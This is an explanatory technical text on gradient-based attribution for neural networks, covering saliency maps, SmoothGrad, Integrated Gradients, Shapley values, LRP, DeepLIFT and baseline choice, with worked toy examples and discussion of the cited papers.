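In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) used the gradient to explain a deep image network, much as Baehrens and colleagues had done for smaller models. Their network was trained on 1.2 million labelled images to sort photographs into 1,000 classes. They wanted to rank the pixels of one image, I₀, by their influence on the score of one class.

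With a linear model, S(I) = w·I + b, they could have ranked the pixels by the size of their weights w. For images close to I₀, a linear formula also approximates the score of a deep network:

S(I) ≈ S(I₀) + w·(I − I₀)

This is the first-order Taylor expansion, and w is now the input gradient at I₀. In the toy network with two hidden units from the first section, the input (1, 1) has a score of 3 and a gradient of (6, −3). If we raise x₁ to 2, the formula gives a score of 9, which is correct. At x₁ = 4 it gives 21, but the true score is 26, because the second hidden unit switches on once x₁ passes 3.

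Simonyan and colleagues turned the gradient into a picture by placing each rate at its pixel's position. A colour pixel has three rates, one per colour, and they kept only the largest absolute value, so rates of 0.2, −0.7 and 0.1 become a brightness of 0.7. The resulting saliency map doesn't show which colour to change or in which direction, although the gradient does. For their published maps, they also averaged over ten cropped and mirrored versions of each image. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses the common name "vanilla gradients" for saliency maps of this kind, to distinguish them from the many later variants.

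### The score or the probability

Simonyan and colleagues differentiated the class score rather than the probability, which Baehrens and colleagues had used. Their reason comes from another experiment in the same paper, in which they generated a typical image of a class. They started with a blank image and adjusted the pixels to raise the class score, with a penalty on large pixel values. The probability could have been raised just by lowering the scores of the other classes, without making the image look more like the intended class. When they tried maximising the probability, the results were less distinct. They then used the score for the saliency maps as well, without a separate argument.

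For saliency maps, the choice depends on what the user wants to know. With two classes, whose scores are s₁ and s₂, the gradient of the first class's probability p is

∇p = p(1 − p)(∇s₁ − ∇s₂)

A pixel that raises the "dog" and "cat" scores equally is bright on a map of the "dog" score and black on a map of the probability. The score map better shows what makes the picture dog-like, while the probability map better shows why the network chose "dog" over "cat".

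The factor p(1 − p) also makes the gradient almost vanish for the predictions the network is most confident about. When "dog" leads by 2 points, p is 0.88 and the factor is about 0.1. When it leads by 7 points, p is 0.999 and the factor is about 0.0009. The gradient of s₁ − s₂ still compares the two classes but doesn't include this factor.

### What one map can show

Simonyan and colleagues took the map to show how important each pixel is, which pixels we would have to change least to affect the score most, and roughly where the object is. Only the claim about small changes follows from the definition of a gradient.

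Importance is ambiguous even in a linear model. If the score is 2x₁ + 0.5x₂ and the input is x₁ = 0.1, x₂ = 4, the score is four times as sensitive to x₁ as to x₂. But x₁ contributes 0.2 to the score and x₂ contributes 2. A saliency map corresponds to the weights alone, while Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) point out in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* that people who debug linear models usually look at the products of weight and input value.

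The gradient accurately shows how small changes to the input affect the score. If we may change only one number, we should choose the one with the largest absolute slope. If we may change every number by up to ε, we should move each one in the direction that raises the score, which adds about ε times the sum of the absolute slopes. For the photograph with 30,000 numbers, slopes with an average size of 0.02 and changes of 0.01 would add about 6 points to the score. Hardly anyone would notice changes of 0.01 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. This is why tiny, carefully chosen alterations, known as adversarial perturbations, can change a network's answer.

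To follow the gradient on handwritten digits, Baehrens and colleagues trained a classifier to separate twos from eights, computed the explanation vector for a digit, and changed the image in equal steps along it. Some twos gained the missing strokes and became eights. One "two" was a dash included in the data by mistake, but its vector still showed which strokes to add and remove. Many eights never became twos, probably because some lay deep inside the group of eights. The researchers also computed the direction only once, at the original image, and it might not remain the best direction after several steps.

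Simonyan and colleagues used the 2013 ImageNet localisation challenge to test whether the bright pixels lie on the object. In this challenge, a system has to draw a box around the object. They treated the brightest 5% of pixels in the saliency map as examples of the object and the dimmest 30% as examples of the background. The map might cover only the most distinctive part of the object, so they used a standard segmentation program to extend both areas to pixels of similar colour. They then drew the box around the largest connected piece of the object area. They repeated this for the network's five most likely classes.

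The method had an error of 46.4%, compared with 29.9% for the winner, which was trained on images with boxes. A year earlier, the group's own system, also trained with boxes, had an error of 50.0% on the same data. So in 2013, a network trained without boxes could locate objects slightly better than a recent system designed for the task. This shows that the maps contain information about location, although the result is partly due to the colour segmentation. A good box also doesn't prove that a map is a good explanation. Sundararajan and colleagues note that context, such as the leaf under a cabbage butterfly, can also contribute to a prediction, and a map that correctly included the leaf would score worse.

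### Where the gradient is zero

A feature can decide the prediction and still have a gradient of zero. Baehrens and colleagues give an example with three clusters of points side by side, where the middle cluster belongs to one class and the outer two to the other. Only the horizontal position determines the class. But the probability of the middle class peaks at the centre of the middle cluster, so its gradient there is zero, and so is the explanation vector.

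They suggest using second derivatives in such cases. The matrix of second derivatives, the Hessian, describes how the function curves. If the probability near the centre is exp(−x₁²), for example, both slopes are zero at x₁ = 0, but the second derivative is −2 along x₁ and 0 along x₂. This difference correctly identifies x₁ as the relevant feature. It doesn't show whether to increase or decrease x₁, because both directions lead out of the class. Where the function is completely flat, the second derivatives are zero too.

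Even a gradient that isn't zero can point the wrong way. The Gaussian process classifiers in the same paper return to a probability of 0.5 far from the training data. At the outer edge of a region where the model predicts the negative class, the probability of the positive class therefore rises as you move away from the data, and the gradients point away from the real positive examples. These gradients are so small that they hardly affect a ranking of features by gradient size, but they would mislead someone who looked only at their direction.

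ReLU networks can be completely flat. Sundararajan and colleagues use the function

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" gives the example of a network with a single input feature, x. Its output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so it gives the feature no credit, although the output would be 0 at x = 0. Because of this flattening, called saturation, gradients violate an axiom the paper calls Sensitivity(a), which requires a non-zero attribution for a feature if an input differs from a baseline only in that feature and the predictions differ. The paper argues that saturation makes gradients focus on irrelevant features in practice, and it introduces Integrated Gradients to fix this.

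The zero gradient at x = 2 correctly indicates that small changes to x do not affect the output, which is useful to an engineer checking how stable the prediction is. But it is wrong as an account of where the output of 1 came from.

### Why raw maps look noisy

A raw saliency map for a real photograph often shows scattered bright dots, many of them on the background. Backpropagation computes the derivative exactly, so the dots are not calculation errors. Researchers disagree about what causes them and whether they contain useful information about the network.

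In *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*, Kim, Koo and colleagues (2019) list three earlier hypotheses for the noise. The scattered pixels may be crucial to the decision. The slopes may fluctuate meaninglessly, because a ReLU network has a different linear formula in every activation region. Or saturation may be the cause, which would explain why important pixels are missing from the map. Kim and colleagues complain that nobody had tested these hypotheses rigorously, although many methods depended on them.

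They proposed their own hypothesis, that networks fail to filter out irrelevant features, which then pass through the ReLUs and receive a gradient. To test whether maps can highlight useless pixels, they covered the upper left corner of every training image in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, with a patch of random values. The patch could not help with the task, yet the trained network's saliency maps were not zero there. In another experiment, they switched off parts of the network's intermediate layers. Switching off the parts corresponding to the object reduced the correct class's lead more than switching off those corresponding to the background, even though background features appeared to pass through the layers about as readily as object features.

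A non-zero slope on the patch means that the network's score changes with the random pixels. The saliency map therefore shows the network's sensitivity correctly, although it is wrong about which pixels carry information about the class. Kim and colleagues conclude that saliency maps can be inaccurate, but the experiment is better evidence that networks respond to irrelevant pixels than that gradients misrepresent what networks do.

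Other researchers attribute noisy gradients to the network's design. According to *The Shattered Gradients Problem* (2017), gradients in standard networks look more like white noise as layers are added. The effect is much weaker in residual networks, which have shortcuts between layers. The analysis covers untrained networks, so the result may not hold after training.

Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023), in *Saliency Strikes Back*, traced much of the noise to max-pooling, an operation that shrinks an image by keeping only the largest value in each small block. When the gradient is passed back through max-pooling, the position of that value receives all of it and the other positions get zero. With average-pooling, all positions share the gradient equally. In ResNet50, a widely used image network, fine-grained noise rose sharply at each max-pooling step, and replacing max-pooling with average-pooling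 reduced it. An untrained ResNet50 showed a similar pattern, so the network had not learned this noise from the data.

Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, instead blame the sharp bend in the ReLU. They replaced it with a rounded version, SoftPlus:

SoftPlus(x) = (1/β) ln(1 + exp(βx))

A larger β makes the bend sharper. They trained networks that were identical except for β, and a sharper bend consistently gave maps with more fine detail. The number of layers made little difference. They conclude that the noise reflects the network's real reliance on fine detail in the image. They support this with a theorem, but its proof treats networks as kernel methods, which are simpler mathematical objects, and they advise caution about applying it.

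These findings are compatible, since pooling and ReLUs can both add noise. The real disagreement is about whether removing the noise loses anything. Muzellec and colleagues filtered the fine detail out of the gradient and found that they could still predict how the output would change when they altered the image slightly, almost as well as with the full gradient. They conclude that the fine detail carries no information, which is too strong. If we altered the image with exactly the pattern that the filter had removed, the filtered gradient would predict no change, even if the output changed a lot. An adversarial perturbation can be such a pattern. The filter is therefore more defensible for finding the relevant part of a photograph than for finding weaknesses in the network.

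Filtering improves scores on a common test. The test ranks pixels by their attributions, then records how quickly the class probability rises when the top pixels are added to a blank image and how quickly it falls when they are removed from the original. Filtering raised the raw gradient's score on ResNet50 from 0.18 to 0.28, but Muzellec and colleagues had chosen the filter's strength to maximise this same score on other images. On a second test, the score fell from 0.40 to 0.39. VarGrad, which maps how much the slopes *vary* around the image, reached 0.36 on the first test without a filter, twice the raw gradient's score. Removing whole groups of pixels is a large change, so the first test does not measure how well a map describes the effect of small changes.

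### Averaging over noisy copies

SmoothGrad, a popular remedy from 2017, makes n copies of the image, adds random noise to each, and averages their gradients:

SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) [∇S(x + ε₁) + … + ∇S(x + εₙ)]

Each ε is a list of random numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) uses about 50 copies and sets σ to 5–20% of the range of pixel values. The extra passes take time, and Muzellec and colleagues measured 0.78 seconds for 100 raw maps and 46.6 seconds for 100 SmoothGrad maps.

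SmoothGrad estimates the gradient of a smoothed network, whose score for an image is the average of the original network's scores over all noisy copies of that image. This works because the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients. Sarpong and Commey point out that it holds only if we average the gradients with their signs. If we take absolute values first, the result is not the gradient of any smoothed network.

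The function f(x) = |x| shows the difference between averaging signed gradients and averaging their absolute values. Its slope is −1 to the left of zero and 1 to the right. At x = 0, half the noisy copies fall on each side, so the signed average is 0, which is the correct slope for the smoothed function at its lowest point. The average of the absolute values is 1. That is a reasonable measure of how strongly the output reacts near zero, but it shows no direction and can't be used to predict the effect of a change. Both versions are called SmoothGrad. Sarpong and Commey write the formula with absolute values, while Mehrpanah and colleagues average the signed gradients, so a reader of a smoothed map needs to know which version it uses.

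Smoothing helps only a little with saturation. For f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 pushes about 2% of the noisy copies below 1, where the slope is 1. This raises the average slope from 0 to about 0.02, which still gives x little of the credit for the output.

The noise can also push pixels outside the valid range. If white is the maximum brightness, half the noisy copies of a white pixel are brighter than white. *AdaptGrad* (2024) finds that such values introduce new noise into almost every SmoothGrad map, and proposes choosing the random values to suit the valid range.

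A more basic objection is that SmoothGrad explains the smoothed network, while the user receives predictions from the original. Mehrpanah and colleagues call the difference between the two networks' gradients an "explanation gap" and estimate it by comparing how fine the detail is, on average, in the two maps. For a ReLU network trained on Imagenette, a small selection of ImageNet classes, the raw gradient scored 0.390 and SmoothGrad 0.286, a gap of 0.104. For a network trained with a rounded ReLU, the raw gradient scored 0.202, and smoothing changed it by only about 0.005. On a vision transformer, smoothing made almost no difference.

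This estimate can miss large errors because it compares only the amount of detail. If we moved an entire map 50 pixels to the left, the estimated gap would be zero. But the underlying objection holds, since *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* still describes it as uncertain whether the noise encodes real features of the model or comes from the limits of the method. Until that is settled, users can't be sure that the noise SmoothGrad removes is irrelevant.

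### Training networks to have readable gradients

Adversarial training, like rounding off the ReLU, changes the network instead of the map. It teaches a network to resist small perturbations. At each training step, an algorithm searches for the slight alteration of an image that most increases the network's error, and the network then learns from the altered image. In *Robust Explainability*, Nielsen, Dera and colleagues (2021) review several studies in which the saliency maps of such networks look much more like the object. Tsipras and colleagues described this as an "unexpected benefit". Etmann and colleagues found it in robust networks regardless of how they became robust. The further an image lies from the nearest point where the decision would change, the more closely its saliency map resembles the image.

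The first-order approximation suggests why. If an attacker may change every pixel by up to ε, the error can rise by about ε times the sum of its absolute slopes. Adversarial training therefore reduces this sum, most easily by shrinking the slopes for pixels that don't help with the task. The remaining slopes should be concentrated on fewer pixels. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) confirms that adversarially trained networks have sparser maps, which are also more stable when random noise is added to the image.

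Some of these maps are still brittle. The same paper adds a blurring filter to the network's intermediate layers during adversarial training. It reports that the maps become more stable, stay sparse, and do no worse on a faithfulness test that removes pixels.

A map that looks right to people may still be a poor explanation of what the network did. Nielsen and colleagues warn that judging maps by eye favours maps that highlight what a person would have looked at, when the network may have used something else. For example, if a network recognises boats by the water around them, a map that outlines the boat looks better than one that highlights the water but represents the network's decision less accurately.

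This warning applies most to methods that clean up the map after training. With adversarial training, the readable map is the raw gradient of the network in use, so it describes that network's sensitivity as exactly as a noisy map describes an ordinary network's. The improvement also supports the view that some of the noise reflects the network's actual sensitivity, since changing what the network learned removed it. But a readable map explains only the network it came from. A hospital that uses an ordinary network for diagnosis can't explain the results with an adversarially trained copy, because the two may respond to different parts of the scan even when they give the same answer.

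## How can a prediction be divided among its input features?

The gradient shows how small changes to the input would affect the output, but people often want to know how much of the output is due to each feature. Suppose a network sets a customer's insurance premium £300 above the standard rate. She may ask how much of the £300 is due to her age and how much to her driving record. The answer is a list of each feature's contribution, meaning its share of the output relative to some point of comparison.

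### From weights to contributions

In a linear model, as the previous section noted, a feature contributes its weight times its value. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of a model that predicts a person's capital in ten years from two investments:

capital = 1.05x₁ + 10x₂

If the person invests $100,000 in x₁ and $1,000 in x₂, then x₁ contributes $105,000 of the final $115,000 and x₂ contributes $10,000, although x₂ has the larger weight.

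These figures compare the person with somebody who invests nothing. This comparison input is called the baseline, and it represents the absence of evidence. For photographs, it is often a black image. If the person had inherited $90,000 of x₁, we might prefer a baseline of (90,000, 0), and x₁ would then contribute only $10,500. In general, feature i of a linear model contributes wᵢ(xᵢ − xᵢ′), where x′ is the baseline.

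A deep network has no fixed weight for each input feature, but the slope of its output at the given input can take that weight's place. Gradient times input multiplies each feature's value by its slope, xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ. Researchers first proposed this method in 2016 to produce sharper heatmaps. Ancona and colleagues note that some of the sharpness may come from multiplying the gradient map by a sharp photograph.

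For curved functions, gradient times input need not produce attributions that sum to the change in output. Take f = x₁x₂ at the input (1, 3), with a baseline of (0, 0). The output rises from 0 to 3, so the attributions should sum to 3. The slope for x₁ is x₂ and the slope for x₂ is x₁, so the gradient is (3, 1) and gradient times input is (3, 3). These attributions sum to 6 because each feature gets credit for the whole product.

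The toy network with two hidden units from the first section has the same problem. At the input (3, 2), its score is 17 and its gradient is (11, 2), so gradient times input is (33, 4), which sums to 37. The local linear model there is 11x₁ + 2x₂ − 20, and gradient times input leaves out the constant −20, which belongs to neither feature.

### Averaging the slopes along the way

Gradient times input uses the slope at the end of the journey from baseline to input as if it applied to the whole journey. Sundararajan and colleagues proposed averaging the slopes instead. Their method, Integrated Gradients, moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input and multiplies each feature's average slope by the distance that the feature has moved:

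IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(x′ + t(x − x′)) dt

Here t runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. For x₁x₂, the path consists of the points (t, 3t). The slope for x₁ is 3t, which averages 1.5, and x₁ increases by 1, so it contributes 1.5. The slope for x₂ is t, which averages 0.5, and x₂ increases by 3, so it also contributes 1.5. The total is 3, which equals the change in x₁x₂ from the baseline to the input.

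Software approximates the integral by dividing the path into m equal steps and averaging the gradients:

IGᵢ(x) ≈ (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × (1/m) × Σₖ ∂f/∂xᵢ(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′)), for k = 1, …, m

With 20 steps, each feature in the example gets 1.575, and the total of 3.15 is 5% too high, but with 300 steps the total falls to 3.01. Sundararajan and colleagues usually needed between 20 and 300 steps to come within 5%, although a translation network needed up to 1,000. They advise users to compare the total with the actual change in output and add steps if the two don't match.

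This comparison works because Integrated Gradients has a property called completeness: the contributions add up to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline. To prove it, let g(t) = f(x′ + t(x − x′)) be the output at point t of the path. By the chain rule,

g′(t) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∂f/∂xᵢ(x′ + t(x − x′))

Integrating both sides from t = 0 to t = 1 gives g(1) − g(0) = f(x) − f(x′) on the left and the sum of the contributions on the right.

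The original paper applied this argument to any function that is continuous and has a gradient almost everywhere. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, point out that these conditions are too weak. Cantor's staircase is a counterexample, since it rises from 0 to 1 although its slope is zero almost everywhere. They repair the proof by also requiring that the function's steepness have an upper limit and that the gradient exist at almost every point of the path itself. ReLU networks meet the first condition but can fail the second. For max(x₁, x₂), the two features are equal everywhere on the straight path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), so the gradient does not exist anywhere on that path.

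Integrated Gradients also handles saturation. The function 1 − ReLU(1 − x) from the previous section has a slope of zero at x = 2. From 0 to 2, the slope is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so the average is 0.5. Multiplying this average by the distance of 2 gives x the full credit of 1.

In the toy network, one hidden unit is on along the whole path from (0, 0) to (3, 2), and the other switches on after 80% of it. The average slopes are 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 11 = 7 for x₁ and 0.8 × (−3) + 0.2 × 2 = −2 for x₂. The contributions are therefore 21 and −4, which sum to 17. Although x₂ has a negative contribution, its slope at the input is 2, so a small increase in x₂ would raise the score. A contribution is therefore not a guide to the effect of a small change. A later section covers how far one method can both divide a prediction among features and describe the effects of small changes.

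Because the contributions add up, we can also express them as percentages. Sundararajan and colleagues examined a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a biological target. For one molecule, bonded pairs of atoms contributed 46% of the score and all other pairs contributed −3%. In a related network, several atoms of one molecule had identical contributions although they were bonded to different neighbours. This led the researchers to a design flaw that had kept the network from properly combining the information about atoms and pairs.

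### The axioms

Sundararajan and colleagues justified their method mainly by argument, because they thought that tests could not settle the matter. If deleting the highlighted pixels has a surprising effect on the prediction, the fault may lie with the attribution, the network or the unnatural picture that the deletion created. They therefore listed properties, or axioms, that any attribution method should have:

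- Sensitivity(a), from the previous section: if only one feature differs from the baseline and the output changes, that feature gets a non-zero attribution.
- Sensitivity(b): a feature that the function does not depend on gets zero.
- Implementation Invariance: two networks that compute the same function get the same attributions.
- Linearity: if a model is a weighted sum of two other models, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs.
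- Symmetry: if swapping two features never changes the output, and the two have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline, they get equal attributions.

Integrated Gradients has all of these properties, except in special cases such as max(x₁, x₂) where the gradient does not exist along the path. It uses only the function's gradients, which are the same however a network computes the function. The slope for an unused feature is always zero, so that feature receives no attribution. If only one feature differs from the baseline, the others also receive none, so completeness gives that feature the entire change in output. LIME can fail Sensitivity(a), as the raw gradient does, because its altered copies of the input may all lie on a flat part of the function.

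Much of this theory comes from economic work on how participants should share the cost of a joint project. The features correspond to the participants' demands and the output to the total bill, so completeness means that the shares add up to the bill. Integrated Gradients corresponds to a cost-sharing method that Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley published in 1974.

### One left shoe and three right shoes

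Economists have more than one way to share a cost, and complete methods can disagree even about simple functions. Suppose a shop has one left shoe and three right shoes, so it can sell min(1, 3) = 1 pair. How much of that pair is due to the left shoe?

On the straight path from (0, 0) to (1, 3), left shoes are always scarcer, so only another left shoe would make another pair. The slope is therefore 1 for left shoes and 0 for right shoes, and Integrated Gradients gives the left shoe all the credit.

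Shapley values are instead computed by switching the features from their baseline values to their input values one at a time. A feature's Shapley value is the change in output when it is switched, averaged over all possible orders. For example, suppose the output is 1 if a left shoe and a right shoe are both present, and 0 otherwise. Whichever shoe is added second raises the output from 0 to 1 and gets all the credit. Each shoe is second in half of the orders, so each has a Shapley value of one half.

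Sundararajan and colleagues call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one of these results. Integrated Gradients shows which feature limited the output, while Shapley values reflect that neither kind of shoe is useful without the other. The supplier of the right shoes could fairly object to getting nothing, and the supplier of the left shoe to an equal split with someone who delivered two shoes too many.

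The example also shows how abruptly Integrated Gradients attributions can change. For min(x₁, x₂), x₁ gets all the credit at (1, 1.01) and x₂ gets all of it at (1.01, 1), while the two features have equal Shapley values at both points. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method and Extensions to Internal Neuron* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) proves that for networks with ReLU or max units, the change in attributions relative to a change in the input may be unbounded, but that it is bounded if the gradient changes only gradually.

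Other examples make Shapley values look worse. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) consider the function x₁¹⁰⁰x₂ with a baseline of zero and an input of (2, 2). The output is 2¹⁰¹, a product of 101 twos, of which x₁ supplies 100. Integrated Gradients gives x₁ 100/101 of the credit, while Shapley values split it equally. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn call the equal split naive, although the output would still be zero if x₂ were zero.

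Shapley values and Integrated Gradients are each the only method that satisfies its own list of axioms, so this kind of result cannot show which method is better. Deng and colleagues consider it a strong justification for Shapley values, but it also applies to Integrated Gradients. To choose between the methods, users have to decide which axioms matter for their problem.

Shapley values also take a lot of computation. A greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 features, and the number of possible orders has more than 35,000 digits. Even a single order takes 10,000 runs of the network. Many of the intermediate inputs mix pixels from the image and the baseline, which makes them unlike anything in the network's training data. Sundararajan and colleagues suspect that this could distort the attributions.

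SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, made Shapley values popular in machine learning. One version, KernelSHAP, estimates them from a sample of feature combinations and needs no access to the network's interior. *Playing the Network Backward*, a 2026 paper on attribution methods, tested KernelSHAP on a vision transformer, using 80 patches per image as features instead of individual pixels. KernelSHAP took 6.71 seconds per image, compared with 0.02 seconds for the gradient.

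### Passing the score backwards

Another family of methods passes the score back through the network, one layer at a time, until it reaches the features. In layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which dates from 2015, each unit divides its share of the score, called its relevance, among its inputs in proportion to how much each contributed to the unit's weighted sum.

In the toy network at (3, 2), the score of 17 consists of 12 from the unit h₁ and 5 from h₂. The unit h₁ computes 2x₁ − x₂, which is 6 − 2 = 4. It therefore passes 12 × 6/4 = 18 to x₁ and 12 × (−2)/4 = −6 to x₂. The unit h₂ computes x₁ + x₂ − 4, which is 3 + 2 − 4 = 1, so it passes 15 to x₁, 10 to x₂ and −20 to its bias. In total, x₁ receives 33 and x₂ receives 4.

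These numbers equal gradient times input. Ancona and colleagues prove that this basic rule always gives that result in networks whose only nonlinear parts are ReLUs, as *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) had also shown. The rule is equivalent to backpropagation with each unit's slope replaced by its output divided by its weighted sum. For a ReLU, that ratio is 1 if the unit is on and 0 if it is off, just like the slope. For a sigmoid unit, the ratio is unbounded. For example, a weighted sum of 0.01 gives an output of about 0.5, so the ratio is about 50. In Ancona and colleagues' experiments, LRP failed to produce meaningful attributions for sigmoid networks.

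*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) uses a baseline to avoid these problems. Its method, DeepLIFT, runs both the baseline and the input through the network and passes the differences back. DeepLIFT's Rescale rule replaces each unit's slope with a multiplier, the change in the unit's output divided by the change in its weighted sum.

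In the toy network, the weighted sum of h₂ rises from −4 at the baseline to 1 at the input, and its output rises from 0 to 1, so its multiplier is 1/5. The two features raised the sum by 3 and 2, so they get 3 and 2 of the 5 points that h₂ adds to the score. From h₁ they get 18 and −6, as before, so their totals are 21 and −4. The bias gets nothing because it is the same for the baseline and the input.

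The table compares the methods on this example. The last row shows how much the score falls when we set one feature to zero and leave the other unchanged.

| Method | x₁ | x₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input, basic LRP | 33 | 4 | 37 |
| Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT (Rescale) | 21 | −4 | 17 |
| Shapley values | 17.5 | −0.5 | 17 |
| Setting one feature to zero | 17 | −1 | 16 |

DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients agree here because the network has only one hidden layer. Along a straight path, the weighted sum of each unit in that layer changes at a constant rate, so DeepLIFT's multiplier equals the unit's average slope. With more layers the two methods can differ, but Ancona and colleagues found them very highly correlated on most of the networks they tested. They consider DeepLIFT a good approximation of Integrated Gradients, and a faster one because it needs only one backward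 pass.

The approximation fails when a network multiplies signals, as the gates of some language networks do. Ancona and colleagues give the example ReLU(x₁ − 1) × ReLU(x₂). At (3, 2) the output is 4, but their formulation of the Rescale rule assigns 4 to each feature. The total of 8 violates completeness, which DeepLIFT was designed to satisfy.

DeepLIFT can also give different attributions for networks that compute the same function. Sundararajan and colleagues compare

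f = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

g = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

The inputs to the two networks' outer units differ only when x₁ is below 1, and then both networks output 0. At (3, 1), both output 1. With a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients gives (1.5, −0.5) for both networks, while DeepLIFT gives (1.5, −0.5) for f but (2, −1) for g. In f, the outer unit's input starts at −1 and must rise above 0 before the unit switches on. This gives the unit a multiplier of 1/2, which halves the credit of both features. In g, an earlier unit has already subtracted the 1 from x₁, so only x₁ loses credit.

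This problem arises where several inputs meet in one unit and the rule has to divide a finite change among them. Sundararajan and colleagues explain it differently, saying that the chain rule holds for slopes but not for ratios of finite changes. That is not quite right, because in a single chain of units the intermediate changes cancel and the ratios multiply correctly.

They report the same defect in LRP, but there it depends on how the rule treats the biases. If the biases receive their share of the relevance, LRP gives the same result as gradient times input, (3, −1) for both networks. If the features receive all the relevance, the results are (1.5, −0.5) for f and (2, −1) for g.

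Whether this is a defect depends on what the user wants to know. A user who asks how the features determine the output should get the same answer for f and g, especially since training could have produced either network. But an engineer who wants to trace the signal through particular units may want the explanation to depend on those units.

The Rescale rule gives all the credit to the scarcer shoe, which Shrikumar and colleagues consider misleading because both inputs matter. For such cases they also offer the RevealCancel rule, which separates what pushes a unit up from what pushes it down. It measures each part's effect before and after adding the other, then averages the two measurements. *ISeeU* (2019), a study of death predictions in intensive care, explains that this amounts to computing Shapley values for the two parts at each unit. For min(1, 3), RevealCancel gives each input half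 the credit, so DeepLIFT can produce either division, depending on the rule.

### Choosing a baseline

All contributions depend on the baseline, even when the output to be divided stays the same. For the function x₁x₂ at (1, 3), the baselines (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 3) all give an output of 0, so the amount to divide is always 3. With (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives each feature 1.5. With (1, 0), only x₂ differs from the baseline, so it gets all 3, and with (0, 3), x₁ gets all 3 for the same reason.

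Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with a score close to zero and no signal of its own. A low score alone is not enough. A photograph of a microscope with a tiny adversarial perturbation might score zero for "elephant", but the attributions would partly describe the microscope. They use a black image as the baseline for images and set all token embeddings to zero for text. The text baseline does not correspond to any real sentence, but they argue that it works because training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings.

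A black baseline is a poor choice if dark pixels matter, because a black pixel in the photograph matches the baseline and always gets an attribution of zero. In an example from Lundstrom and colleagues, the pixels of a blackbird would get no credit for the network recognising it. One remedy is to average the results for a black and a white baseline. Another is Expected Gradients, which averages over baselines drawn from the training data. Its attributions add up to the output minus the *average* output of the baselines. Expected Gradients need not take much more computation, because each run of the network can use a new random baseline and a random point on its path. According to *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026), one point per baseline works well.

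Shrikumar and colleagues suggest that users ask what they want to measure differences against. For DNA sequences, they used either the average frequencies of the four bases or shuffled copies of the sequence. Comparing against shuffled copies shows what the order of the bases contributes. Similarly, a rejected loan applicant might compare herself with the average applicant or with someone who was barely accepted. The contributions would differ, but each set would be correct for its own comparison.

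### Is the straight line special?

A path method averages slopes along a route from the baseline to the input, which need not be straight. Lerma and Lucas illustrate this with x₁x₂. If we draw the route on a graph with x₁ across and x₂ up, the contribution of x₁ is the area below the route and that of x₂ is the area above it. Between (0, 0) and (1, 3), the two areas form a rectangle of area 3. The straight line cuts it in half. A route that first raises x₁ and then x₂ gives all 3 to x₂, and the reverse order gives all 3 to x₁. Every route satisfies completeness, so completeness does not determine which one to take. Shapley values average the contributions over all the routes that change one feature at a time.

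The 2017 paper supported the straight line with two claims that were too strong. It stated that only path methods satisfy Implementation Invariance, Sensitivity(b), Linearity and completeness, and that only the straight line also satisfies symmetry.

Lundstrom and colleagues found that the claim about path methods relied on a theorem about cost sharing, where extra demand never lowers the total cost and nobody's share is negative. The theorem does not apply to networks, because a network's score can fall as a feature increases. Routes that double back satisfy the same four axioms but lie outside the class that the theorem describes. To exclude them, Lundstrom and colleagues added an axiom called non-decreasing positivity, which requires that no feature get a negative attribution if the output never falls as the features move from the baseline towards the input. With this axiom, the only methods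 left are averages over routes that never double back.

Lerma and Lucas refuted the claim about symmetry. The symmetry axiom applies only when two features start with equal values and end with equal values, so the route may curve in all other cases. They admit that their counterexample is artificial, and see no reason to give up the straight line unless another route is justified.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn repaired this part by requiring that attributions not depend on units of measurement, so that converting a temperature from Fahrenheit to Celsius leaves its contribution unchanged. The route must then have the same shape for every input, and the straight line is the only such route that also satisfies symmetry. The result covers only methods that use a single route, so it does not exclude Shapley values, which average over many routes.

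They also prove that Integrated Gradients is the only method that satisfies certain other lists of axioms. One list includes proportionality: if the output depends only on the sum of the features, each feature's contribution must be proportional to its value. This makes sense when several people invest in one fund, but the researchers concede that it seems less natural for machine learning. They think a single best attribution method is unlikely to exist, since economists have proved that no way of sharing costs satisfies all desirable properties.

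### New paths and new shares

Most researchers who use a path other than the straight line do so for practical reasons. The straight path from a black image to a photograph brightens everything at once, including texture and noise, and the network's slopes along it can be erratic. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) describes a path that first changes the pixels with the smallest slopes, and includes a proof that this path preserves symmetry.

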